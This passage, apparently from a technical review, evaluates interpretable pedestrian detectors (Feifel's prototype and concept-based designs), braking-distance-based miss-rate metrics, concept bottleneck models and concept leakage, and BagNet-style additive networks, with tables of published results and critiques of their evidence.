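Four prototypes lower the miss rate by 1.1 points compared with the simplified CSP, but raise it by 2.8 points, a relative increase of a quarter, compared with the published CSP. The simplified CSP's miss rate is 14.90 percent in the paper's table but 15.52 percent in its text, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Using the figure from the text would make the improvement over the simplified CSP larger.

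The simplified version leaves out the published detector's small correction to each box's centre and its averaging of the network's weights over the course of training. Removing the centre correction alone worsens the published CSP's result by only 0.4 points. The other 3.5 points of the gap must come from the missing weight averaging or from other differences in training.

The simplified baseline is the right one for isolating the effect of the prototypes, because CSPP also lacks those features. But it can't show that prototypes would still help a well-trained detector, which has fewer errors left to correct. A carmaker could also use the published CSP instead. The experiment therefore supports "no accuracy cost" only for adding prototypes to a weak detector.

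In the dissertation, Feifel uses a much stronger baseline called CSO (center, scale and offset). With an HRNet backbone, CSO scores 8.8 percent on CityPersons, against 8.7 percent for the best detector in Feifel's comparison, which ends in 2022. With MDLA, a lighter backbone, it scores 9.6 percent, but that is the best of several attempts. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), Feifel, Franke and colleagues trained CSO 11 times with each of four backbones, and the average for MDLA was 10.5 percent.

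### Miss rates for the pedestrians a car must brake for

The same paper replaces the benchmark's equal treatment of all pedestrians with categories based on braking. It calculates the distance a car needs to stop as

$$d = 2 + 4 + \left\lceil \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} \right\rceil + \lceil v\,t \rceil$$

in metres. Here v is the speed, μ = 0.3 is a friction coefficient low enough for a slippery road, g is gravitational acceleration and t = 0.4 seconds is the processing time. The 2 is a safety margin, and the 4 is the distance from the car's rear axle to its front. At 30 km/h the result is 22 metres. The dissertation gives 24 metres for the same values and 48 metres for 50 km/h, where the formula gives 45, but the difference hardly affects the categories.

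Feifel calls pedestrians within 24 metres the foreground and those between 24 and 48 metres the background. Both groups include only clearly visible people, not those mostly hidden behind objects or other pedestrians. The Cityscapes validation images, which CityPersons also uses, contain 416 people in the foreground group and 662 in the background group.

False alarms also fall into categories. A box with the wrong size or a slightly wrong position still correctly indicates that someone is there. Only boxes that are neither centred on a real pedestrian nor substantially overlapping one count as ghost detections.

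The filtered log-average miss rate, FLAMR, is the usual log-average miss rate restricted to one group of pedestrians. It averages the miss rate over nine confidence thresholds, at which the detector produces between 0.01 and 1 false alarms of any kind per image. A variant, FLAMRg, counts only ghost detections as false alarms, not extra boxes around real people, so its values are usually lower.

These categories change which detector looks best. Across the 44 trained detectors, the standard score closely tracked performance in the background but tracked performance in the foreground less well. Feifel and colleagues also looked for the threshold at which each detector missed the fewest foreground pedestrians. Even at a confidence threshold of 0.01, seven of the 44 each missed one person. Missing so few people also meant producing many false alarms, and even the detector with the fewest produced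 about one ghost detection for every two images.

### The prototype detector against its baseline

The dissertation's prototype detector, PPD, is a revised CSPP. It uses the MDLA backbone and the same weight averaging as CSO, and it predicts the width and centre correction as well as the height. Feifel reports these miss rates on Cityscapes, in percent:

| Detector and backbone | Foreground FLAMRg | Background FLAMRg | Foreground FLAMR | Background FLAMR |
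|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, MDLA | 1.16 | 3.07 | 2.18 | 5.07 |
| PPD, MDLA | 0.16 | 3.66 | 0.92 | 6.89 |
| CSO, HRNet | 0.08 | 2.71 | 1.00 | 4.93 |

With the same backbone, the prototype detector misses about five fewer of the 416 people in the foreground and about a dozen more of the 662 in the background, based on FLAMR. The figures support Feifel's conclusion that the design does not harm detection in the foreground. But a car travelling at 50 km/h has to brake for the background pedestrians too, so the extra misses there also matter for safety.

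The drop from 1.16 to 0.16 percent is less impressive than it looks. One missed person in 416 is a miss rate of 0.24 percent, so an average of 0.16 is possible only if the detector missed nobody at one or more of the nine thresholds. Zero has no logarithm, so the software must have substituted a small positive number, and the score depends heavily on that number. For example, a detector that misses 1 percent of people at eight thresholds and nobody at the ninth scores 0.13 percent if the software replaces the zero with one in ten billion. The fall in foreground FLAMR from 2.18 to 0.92 is better evidence of an improvement.

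The way Feifel selects networks adds further uncertainty. The training software saves a copy of the network after every pass through the data, and the reported result comes from the copy that scored best on the chosen metric on the validation images. When Feifel retrained the ordinary MDLA detector and selected by the new metrics instead of the standard one, the detector's foreground FLAMRg fell from 2.61 to 1.16, a larger change than the one attributed to the prototypes.

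An ordinary CSO with HRNet also beats the prototype detector on three of the four measures and nearly equals it on the fourth, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would change the backbone. Feifel did not combine prototypes with HRNet, so we don't know whether prototypes would improve that detector too.

### What the prototypes have learned

PPD computes the confidence at a grid position with latent vector z from its squared distances to the prototypes p_l:

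$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Gamma}}, \qquad \Gamma = \eta + \sum_{l=1}^{4} \alpha_l\, \frac{m_l - \|z - p_l\|^2}{s_l}$$

Here m_l and s_l are the mean and standard deviation of the distances to prototype l, and the weights α_l and the constant η come from training.

Feifel describes a structured latent space in which pedestrian-centre vectors lie near the prototypes and background vectors lie further away. The dissertation supports this with a plot of both groups' distances, in which the two distributions are clearly separate for each prototype. However, the plot's axis is marked only from 2.42 to 2.44, so differences of less than 1 percent in distance apparently separate people from background, and the division by s_l magnifies them. The detector can use such differences reliably, but describing its reasoning as "this resembles a known pedestrian" somewhat overstates the resemblance.

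Feifel shows the five pedestrians closest to each of the four prototypes and acknowledges that the prototypes' individual characteristics are hard to tell apart. The training loss may be partly responsible. To prevent the network from using only one prototype, Feifel added a term based on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, that penalises differences between a pedestrian's distances to the four prototypes. The term therefore favours placing each pedestrian equally far from all four, which works against specialisation. Feifel gave it a small weight to limit this effect.

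An assessor can therefore see that prototype 3 contributed to a detection but can't say what prototype 3 means. This is a weaker result than ProtoPNet's, where an assessor can at least trace each prototype to a patch of a photograph.

### Named body parts beside an ordinary box predictor

Feifel's next design, introduced in *Leveraging Interpretability* (2021) as concept-based pedestrian detection (CPD), assigns each reference vector to a body part in advance. It learns one concept vector each for head, torso, arm and leg from images in which every pixel of a person has a body-part label. The network labels a grid position as a given part, such as leg, if the latent vector there lies within a critical distance of that part's concept vector. The loss pulls correctly labelled positions towards their concept vector and pushes others away until they lie at least three times the critical distance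 from it.

The result is a map of body parts that a person can check against the image. But the boxes come from a separate branch, which uses the same kind of centre, scale and offset head as CSO and which the paper's abstract calls "non-interpretable". The two outputs are combined only at the end, when a rule rejects any box that contains no body part. This rule can remove a false detection, but it can't add a box around a person whose head and legs the network has found. It would therefore be wrong to say that CPD drew a box because it recognised a head and a torso. In this respect CPD is less interpretable than PPD, whose prototypes do determine the confidence of each box.

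The rule does not require concept vectors either. CSOS, Feifel's baseline for CPD, predicts body parts with ordinary layers and applies the same rule. *Interpretable Model Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, 2023) places a comparable check outside the detector. A separate network checks each detected region for concepts such as arms and legs, and the software compares that network's classification with the detector's.

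For the main comparison of CPD with CSOS, Feifel uses SynPeDS, a collection of computer-generated street scenes from KI Absicherung with 2,083 clearly visible foreground pedestrians in its validation images. The figures are percentages of pedestrians missed:

| Measure | CSOS | CPD |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground FLAMRg, MDLA | 2.71 | 2.44 |
| Background FLAMRg, MDLA | 1.95 | 1.69 |
| Foreground FLAMRg, HRNet | 3.24 | 3.38 |
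| Background FLAMRg, HRNet | 1.79 | 1.92 |
| Foreground, at 0.1 ghosts per image | 2.26 | 2.06 |
| Background, at 0.1 ghosts per image | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| Foreground, at one false alarm per image | 1.73 | 1.92 |
| Background, at one false alarm per image | 0.90 | 1.38 |

CPD performs better with MDLA and worse with HRNet. In the foreground, it misses about four fewer people at 0.1 ghosts per image, but about four more at one false alarm of any kind per image. Differences this small between single training runs are weak evidence. Feifel infers that interpretability does not necessarily reduce performance, and that cautious wording is justified on synthetic images.

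An earlier paper, *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection Based on Semantic Concepts* (Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, 2023), reports a less favourable result for CPD when trained on labelled real images and tested on CityPersons. Its log-average miss rate was 14.2 percent, compared with 9.0 percent for the version with ordinary body-part layers and 9.6 percent for the detector without body parts. Adding an hourglass module reduced CPD's rate to 13.3 percent, still 2.5 points higher than that of the ordinary version with the same module. The dissertation does not repeat this experiment.

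The cause may be a failure of training rather than a limit of the design. Without the hourglass, CPD's predicted heads had 0.0 percent overlap with the labelled ones, so the network had not learned the concept of a head. On arms it did better than the ordinary version, with 63.5 percent overlap against 53.0 percent. Even so, this is the only direct comparison of CPD with its baseline after training on labelled real streets, and CPD's miss rate was more than 50 percent higher than the baseline's.

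### From synthetic streets to real ones

CPD needs body-part labels, which are expensive to draw by hand. Computer-generated images can be labeled automatically, since the rendering software records which pixels belong to an arm. However, detectors trained on such images do badly on real streets. Feifel expected concept vectors to reduce this gap, because a rendered arm and a real arm should have similar features.

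The resulting method, ConDA (concept-based domain adaptation), has two stages. CPD first trains on labelled synthetic images. A frozen copy of it then labels real photographs, and a second copy continues training on those labels together with the synthetic images. Boxes with a confidence above 0.6 count as pedestrians, areas between 0.1 and 0.6 are ignored, and the rest is background. Feifel reports the following results on Cityscapes with the MDLA backbone, in percent:

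| Detector | Training | Foreground FLAMRg | Background FLAMRg | Foreground body-part overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSOS | Synthetic | 11.74 | 19.73 | 47.88 |
| CPD | Synthetic | 9.98 | 17.53 | 60.07 |
| ConDA | Synthetic, plus unlabelled real | 3.09 | 9.27 | 66.72 |
| CSOS | Labelled real | 0.24 | 3.58 | 74.94 |

The concept vectors help most clearly with the maps of body parts. After training on synthetic images alone, CPD's map overlaps with the correct one by 60 percent on real images, compared with 48 percent for CSOS. This supports the idea that pulling all arms towards one vector makes the network's representation of an arm depend less on how the arm was drawn.

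The benefit for detecting people is smaller and less certain. Feifel and colleagues trained CPD and an ordinary version of the detector on synthetic data and tested them on CityPersons. When both included the hourglass module, CPD had a log-average miss rate of 34.0 percent, compared with 35.6 for the ordinary version. Without the module, CPD was worse, at 41.0 percent compared with 36.4. More varied training images then lowered CPD's miss rate to 28.7 percent, and adding unlabelled real photographs lowered it to 23.0. The researchers did not put an ordinary detector through the same second stage, so it is unclear how much of ConDA's final improvement depends on concepts.

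ConDA could save a developer a lot of labelling, but it is far from a substitute for labelled real images, since its foreground FLAMRg of 3.09 percent is about 13 times that of the detector trained on them. The dissertation also shows ConDA finding the pedestrian in front of the car in the noisy street image where another detector failed, which is encouraging but only one example.

### What the safety argument gains

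Feifel arranges the evidence under one top-level claim, that pedestrian detection is acceptably safe to operate. One branch addresses the risk of missing clearly visible people close to the car, using the filtered miss rates as evidence. This branch improves on the standard benchmark, but it does not need an interpretable detector, because engineers can compute the same miss rates for any network. Ordinary detectors with HRNet have some of the lowest in the dissertation.

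The other branch of the argument concerns weaknesses inside the network and relies on interpretability. Its main evidence is a set of measurements showing that the latent space has the structure the designers intended. One measurement, the silhouette coefficient, runs from −1 to 1 and compares each vector's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. CPD scores 0.29 and CSOS 0.10. Feifel considers this measure too strict for vectors scattered in the background and proposes another, called cluster quality. Calculated from median distances, it is 0.85 for CPD and 0.52 for CSOS. A stricter version uses nearly the largest distance within a cluster and nearly the smallest distance to the background, so it should never give a higher score than the median version. It gives CPD 0.91, which casts some doubt on these figures.

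Feifel also runs a statistical test and finds that correctly recognised body parts lie significantly closer to their concept vectors than the background does. This result was almost guaranteed, because the network recognises a body part only if its vector lies within the critical distance. The test therefore compares vectors chosen for being close with vectors chosen at random.

Feifel anticipates the objection that engineers could measure clusters in an ordinary network too. Feifel replies that CPD's designers state in advance which structure the latent space should have and why, and then check it, whereas the structure of an ordinary network can only be guessed at afterwards. This is a good reason to trust that CPD's training worked as planned, but it does not establish that the planned structure makes anyone safer. On synthetic images, CPD's clusters are much tighter than those of CSOS,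 yet the two detectors miss about the same number of people. The robustness tests also leave the effect on safety unclear, because Feifel reports that changing the hue of the images lowers the stricter cluster score by 0.11, but not how many more pedestrians CPD then misses.

Feifel uses "verifiable" to mean measurable, and the measurements cover only the images in the validation set. None of this evidence proves how the network will behave, and robustness and uncertainty are marked as unresolved in the safety argument.

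The practical gains are more modest. Engineers can test each body part separately, which is how they found that CPD had not learned heads from real images. They can also look for groups of missed pedestrians that lie close together in the latent space and may share a cause. A car could compare the body-part map with the boxes and treat a pair of legs without a box as a warning, although CPD does not yet do this. For future work, Feifel proposes assembling each pedestrian from the recognised parts, so that detections would be based on the parts rather than just checked against them.

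## Concept bottlenecks: deciding through named properties

Feifel's concept-based detector recognised heads and legs, but a separate branch drew the boxes. A concept bottleneck rules out such a branch by requiring all information to pass through a layer of named concepts before the final decision. A detector built this way could report a pedestrian only from its scores for properties such as "head" and "leg".

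### Two functions and three ways to train them

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and gave it the form that most later work uses. A function g turns an image x into k concept scores, and a second function f turns those scores into the answer:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The function f can be as small as one readable linear layer. Nearly all of the network belongs to g, including the backbone, which stays as opaque as in a prototype network.

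Training needs images with two kinds of label, the correct answer y and the correct concept values c. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from images, f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts, and the developer joins them afterwards. In sequential training, f learns from the scores that the finished g produces, so it can adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

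$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

L_Y penalises wrong answers, L_C penalises wrong scores for concept j, and λ sets the weight of the concept penalty relative to the answer penalty. If λ is close to zero, training does little to make each of the k numbers measure the concept it is named after.

Koh and colleagues tested all three on knee X-rays and on the CUB-200 bird photographs. The X-ray task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. The bird task used 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

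| Training | Knee grade, root-mean-square error | Birds misidentified, % |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knees, but it reduced accuracy on birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Knees were a favourable case because radiologists use those same ten concepts to assign the grade. An ordinary network that learned the bird attributes as a side task, without having to base its predictions on them, misidentified only 16.2 percent of birds. The joint bottleneck was therefore 3.7 points less accurate than a network that had the same labels.

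Bottlenecks made fewer errors than an ordinary network when the background was misleading. The researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 percent of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2 percent. The bottleneck probably did better because several species share each attribute, which weakens the attribute's link to any one background.

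### Correcting a concept score

The bottleneck lets a person change a concept score and see how the answer changes. If a radiologist realises that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can set that score to zero and run f again. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted values with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

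Accurate predictions did not guarantee that corrections would help. The error of a joint model trained on knee data with λ = 0.01 rose slightly after correction, because its scores no longer matched the concepts well. The independent model had the lowest error when all ten concepts were corrected, because its f had learned from true concept values.

No one can correct concept scores while a car is braking, so for a pedestrian detector, correcting them is mainly useful in the laboratory. An engineer could set the "leg" score to zero and measure how far the detector's confidence falls. This would show how the final predictor f uses the score, but not whether the concept predictor g computes it from legs.

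### How a correct score can leak the answer

Suppose a network has to distinguish children from adults through a bottleneck with a single concept, "leg visible". Every training image shows a leg, so the concept's true value is always 1 and carries no information about age. A network that used only the concept's meaning could not tell children from adults.

But g produces a number between 0 and 1. If it gives adults 0.51 and children 0.59, both scores round to "present" and the concept accuracy is 100 percent. f can then separate the two groups perfectly by checking whether the score exceeds 0.55. This is called concept leakage, where a concept score carries information about the answer that isn't part of the concept's meaning.

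Joint training can reward a network for using a concept's score to signal which of two groups an input belongs to. Suppose the concept is present in both groups, and the network scores it 0.51 for one and 0.59 for the other. The usual logarithmic loss is then 0.67 and 0.53, or 0.60 on average. If λ, the weight on the concept loss, is 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, this adds 0.006 to the total loss. But the signal can reduce the prediction loss from 0.69, its value when the network guesses between two equally common groups, to almost zero.

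The explanation "leg visible" is true for every image here but does not show how the network decides. Corrections can also produce wrong answers. If an engineer confirms that an adult's leg is visible and raises the score from 0.51 to 1, the network's answer changes to "child".

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

$$I(y;\hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

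where H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the answer. With equal numbers of children and adults, the true concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and the score leaves none. The leakage is 1 bit, which is the entire answer.

### Experiments that detect leakage

One way to expose leakage is to shrink the bottleneck until its concepts should be too few for an accurate prediction. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee models with one concept at a time. A predictor that received the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained model had an error between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts, so its single score must have carried much more information than the named concept. Independent training gave errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about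 the same as using the true concept values.

Training g without information about the final task does less to encourage leakage, but does not prevent it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained g to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5" on a dataset with every 4 and 5 removed, so both concepts were always absent. A second network that received only the two scores still distinguished odd from even digits with 69 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This was possible because each score depends on how far an image lies from g's boundary for the concept, and that distance differs between the remaining digits.

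A bottleneck for driving video shows signs of the same problem. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that predicts which of seven manoeuvres a driver is about to make, such as a left turn or a lane change. The network takes two videos, one of the road ahead and one that follows the driver's gaze. It merges features from different frames into five groups by content, position and time, and computes 17 scores from the groups. Each score stands for an explanation, such as "nearing an intersection and traffic light is green". A linear layer then predicts the manoeuvre from these scores.

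With the I3D video backbone, accuracy on manoeuvres fell from 74.8 percent without the bottleneck to 73.2 percent with the full design. With another backbone, MViTv2, it rose from 64.0 to 69.7 percent. The merging step probably caused that rise, since a bottleneck without it scored 63.3 percent. The explanations were much less accurate, at 28.3 and 31.2 percent. Their F1 score, which combines false reports and misses and gives partial credit for partly correct sets of explanations, was 44 and 49 percent when pooled over all labels.

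Changing λ in the I3D version gave these results, in percent:

| λ | Manoeuvre accuracy | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 74.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 73.2 | 28.3 |
| 1 | 70.4 | 30.0 |

Karuppasamy and colleagues present this as a trade-off between two tasks. It is also evidence of leakage, because the network predicted manoeuvres best when its explanations were almost always wrong. The 17 scores must have carried information other than the properties they were named after. A passenger could see a wrong reason for a correct prediction, and measuring manoeuvre accuracy would not reveal the error.

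### Hard concepts and unnamed channels

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to soft scores, which the network passes on without rounding. One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. In the example above, 0.51 and 0.59 both become 1, so f can no longer use the leaked information and accuracy drops to 50 percent. Rounded scores, called hard concepts, are easier to read because f uses exactly the values displayed. However, rounding also discards uncertainty, since an uncertain detection of a leg and a confident one become the same input.

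The effect of using a hard bottleneck instead of a soft one depends on the task. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compares hard and soft versions of a bottleneck that selects its own concepts. On ten everyday categories, the hard version needed 90 concepts instead of 34 for about the same accuracy. On seven kinds of skin lesion, the soft version was 2.2 points less accurate than an ordinary classifier, and the hard version was 4.6 points less accurate. On ten dog breeds, however, the hard version was 2.1 points more accurate than the soft version, with 89 concepts instead of 37.

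Rounding is only a partial defence. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random boundaries, captured a surprising amount of information about the images. Ten such concepts can form 1,024 patterns, and f can learn which patterns go with which output.

Some designers also try to reduce leakage by adding unnamed channels for information that the task needs but the list of concepts omits, since training would otherwise push it through the named scores. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The true values of two quantities allow an AUC of at most 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with only those two concepts reached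 0.999, so its two scores also contained information about the third quantity. Adding an unnamed channel did not remove this information from the scores. The channel failed to represent the third quantity consistently and sometimes carried information about the first two.

Unnamed channels can therefore preserve accuracy, but they make the explanation harder to read because part of the decision no longer depends on named properties. Koh and colleagues point out that these channels also interfere with corrections. A person may set "bone spur" to zero while an unnamed channel still carries evidence of the spur.

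*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should not try to eliminate leakage. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model confined to them must lose accuracy. For example, a list without "scales" is inadequate for recognising reptiles. The paper calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections. To encourage this, it proposes training the model to answer correctly when all its concepts have their true values.

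That is a reasonable goal for a tool that works with an expert. The paper goes too far in saying that an incomplete list prevents even leak-free models from fully explaining their predictions. If f receives only hard concepts, they fully determine its output, even when the output is wrong. The missing concept then lowers accuracy, which a test can measure. Leaked information may instead come from a shortcut, such as the scenery behind a bird, that fails in new conditions. A safety assessor cannot ignore such shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that they are a legitimate concern but treats them as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to address it.

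### Taking concepts from vision-language models

Concept labels take a lot of work to produce. Labelling 112 attributes on each of the 11,788 bird photographs requires about 1.3 million yes-or-no judgements. Koh and colleagues found the individual labels so noisy that they replaced them with a majority vote for each species. For the driving videos, annotators watched 1,568 clips of 7 to 15 seconds, and ten people voted on the ambiguous cases. The labels may offset some of this work, since the sequential knee model needed only about a quarter of the images to match the ordinary network.

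Many newer designs get their concept labels from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. The most common choice is CLIP, which scores how well a phrase matches an image. A language model can suggest the phrases. The developer then trains the bottleneck to reproduce CLIP's scores, so nobody has to label concepts by hand.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the resulting concepts match their names, using three image collections with expert labels. On birds, the model Grounding DINO achieved an average precision of 97 percent and recall of 90 percent. On celebrity faces, the best of three models reached 69 and 67 percent. On computer-generated shapes, CLIP reached only 32 and 30 percent, perhaps because its training data included few such images.

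The researchers then compared bottlenecks trained on expert labels with those trained on labels from these models. Their leakage score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much better a simple classifier predicts the answer from learned scores than from the true concepts, starting with the least relevant ones.

| Images and source of concepts | F1 of the answer | AUC of the concepts | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
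| Shapes, experts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes, CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Faces, experts | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Faces, Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds, experts | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds, Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

On shapes, the CLIP-based bottleneck answered correctly almost as often as the expert-labelled one, although its concepts were poor. An AUC of 0.5 normally means guessing, so averages near 0.3 are odd and their exact size should be read with caution, but the contrast with the expert-labelled models is still large. Debole and colleagues used fairly small vision-language models and expect larger ones might label better, so the agreement figures are a weak guide to current models. Better labels alone would not stop leakage, since the expert-labelled face model leaked too.

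### Checking where the network saw a concept

A concept score can also be correct without being based on the relevant part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues made attribution maps for the bird concepts and found that the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, while the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. They suspected that the attribution methods might be partly responsible for these results.

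Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, trace the problem to the data instead. They generated images of three playing cards and used each card as a concept. When the combinations varied, for most concepts 70 to 80 percent of the positive attribution fell on the correct card. In another version, the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together. The network's average concept accuracy was 99.99 percent, but most of its attribution maps no longer highlighted the right card. The training data did not require it to tell the three hearts apart. Heads and torsos also usually appear together in street scenes, so a detector could learn to score "head" from the torso.

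Localised bottlenecks try to tie each concept to a place. In Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), *Show and Tell*, the software draws a red circle at each of 49 positions in a training image and asks CLIP how well every phrase matches the circled area. A linear layer learns to reproduce these scores from the backbone's features, which gives a 7 by 7 map for each concept. The network pools each map into one number and classifies the image from those numbers. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows, where a sparse head is one that uses only a few inputs per class:

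| Images | Concepts | Ordinary head | Bottleneck | Ordinary, sparse | Bottleneck, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4,741 | 76.13 | 76.26 | 74.35 | 75.32 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,544 | 48.56 | 49.38 | 38.46 | 46.73 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 370 | 76.70 | 76.21 | 75.96 | 74.35 |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they seem that a model can explain its decisions without losing accuracy. Their backbone, ResNet-50, supplies 2,048 features, and a linear layer that maps these to 4,741 concepts can preserve all the information. With an unrestricted head, such a layer is hardly a bottleneck. On birds, the backbone supplies 512 features for 370 concepts, so the layer is narrower, and accuracy falls slightly. The sparse results are better evidence that the concepts are useful units, because each class has to rely on only a few of them.

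The concept maps make the explanation easier to question. In one ImageNet photograph, the network mistook traffic lights for a parking meter, and the maps for that area mainly contained signs. Raising the scores for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that area corrected the answer. A still photograph cannot show an ability to change colour, so the score for that concept must reflect something else that CLIP associates with the phrase. In a 25-person study, participants found the bottleneck's concepts more consistent and better named than the neurons of an ordinary ResNet-50. They judged each concept by the five images that activated it most, so the study could not detect leakage through small differences in score.

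### A "verifiable" bottleneck for medical images

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use an image generator, StyleGAN, to check where the network found a concept. They train StyleGAN to produce skin or chest images from a numerical code, and an encoder to find the code that reproduces a given image. The bottleneck computes its concept scores from that code.

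To locate a concept, the software shifts the code by several step sizes in the direction that raises or lowers the concept's score. It generates an image for each step and compares it with the unshifted reproduction. Pixels count as part of the concept if they are among the 5 percent that change most for at least five step sizes. If the pixels marked as "fracture" cover a pacemaker, a doctor has reason to reject the score.

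"Verifiable" here has the weakest of its three senses. A person can check where the network detected a concept, but nobody has proved anything about the network. The map shows only differences between two generated images, so a small lesion that the encoder failed to reproduce will not appear in it. Large steps may change other features that usually accompany the concept, so the method selects areas that stand out across several step sizes.

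Localisation did not noticeably reduce concept accuracy. On 3,611 skin images with seven concepts, the average F1 score was 63 percent, the same as for a rival model trained on regions that people had marked. On chest X-rays it was 39 percent, the same as for a plain concept bottleneck. If precision and recall were both 39 percent, 61 percent of reported findings would be false and the network would miss 61 percent of real ones. Fang and colleagues judge the maps only from example images, although they could have measured them against the marked regions in the skin collection.

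### Choosing concepts first and naming them later

AnyBottle, the October 2026 system from Stammer and colleagues, reverses the usual order by finding candidate concepts before naming them. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few patterns from a dictionary of 8,192. The bottleneck learns to imitate an ordinary classifier that uses the same frozen backbone.

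AnyBottle adds concepts one at a time. It finds the images on which the bottleneck differs most from the teacher, then the patches that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck. Patterns active in those patches become candidates. If R is the part of the teacher's output that the current concepts do not yet explain, and **c**_j lists the activations of pattern j over all images, each candidate's score is approximately

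$$s_j = \frac{\|\mathbf{c}_j^{\top} R\|}{\|\mathbf{c}_j\|}$$

The highest-scoring candidate concept joins the bottleneck. After selection, the final layer learns to classify with any number of concepts, taken in the order they were discovered, so easy images need fewer. Two concepts were enough for 90 percent confidence on a photograph of a gorilla, while a harder photograph of a polar bear needed 14 for 95 percent.

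The bottleneck was 0.3 points more accurate than the teacher on ten everyday categories, using 34 concepts, and 1.1 points more accurate on 102 kinds of flower, using 166. It was 1.8 points less accurate on ten dog breeds, using 37 concepts, and 2.2 points less accurate on seven skin lesion diagnoses, using 447. The teacher has the same frozen backbone as the bottleneck, so these figures don't include any accuracy a developer could gain by training the whole network for the task.

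An automated agent names each selected concept by generating or editing images and observing which changes affect its activation. It named one concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the images that activated the concept more plausibly showed chainsaw handles. With a few dozen concepts, a person can review every name, which would be impractical for the full dictionary.

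Naming the concepts correctly would still not make the reasoning sound. AnyBottle selects concepts because they reproduce the teacher's behaviour, so, as Stammer and colleagues warn, it will also reproduce the teacher's shortcuts. If the teacher recognised pedestrians by the stripes of a zebra crossing, a well-made bottleneck would include a concept for the stripes, though a reviewer could at least find it in the list.

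## Networks whose output is an exact sum of input contributions

Designers of prototype and concept networks often need an attribution map to show which pixels produced a score, and that map may be unfaithful. Some researchers have therefore built networks whose output is a sum with one term for each patch or pixel. These terms form the map, and anyone can check that they add up to the output.

### BagNets: adding up evidence from small patches

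The simplest such network is BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They started from ResNet-50, in which a latent vector can depend on the entire image. By replacing most of the filters that combine neighbouring positions with filters that use a single position, they limited each latent vector to a square patch of 33, 17 or 9 pixels a side. A linear layer scores every patch for every class, and the network averages the scores:

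$$S_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} v_c \cdot \phi(x_u)$$

Here x_u is one of the n patches, φ(x_u) is its vector of 2,048 features, and v_c is the vector of weights for class c. A patch's contribution depends only on the pixels inside it. If an engineer edits two parts of an image that are more than a patch width apart, the combined effect on the score is exactly the sum of the separate effects.

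The drawback is that the network's output does not depend on how the patches are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five loose wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. A BagNet for pedestrians could similarly add up evidence from a head, a coat and two legs even if they did not belong to one body.

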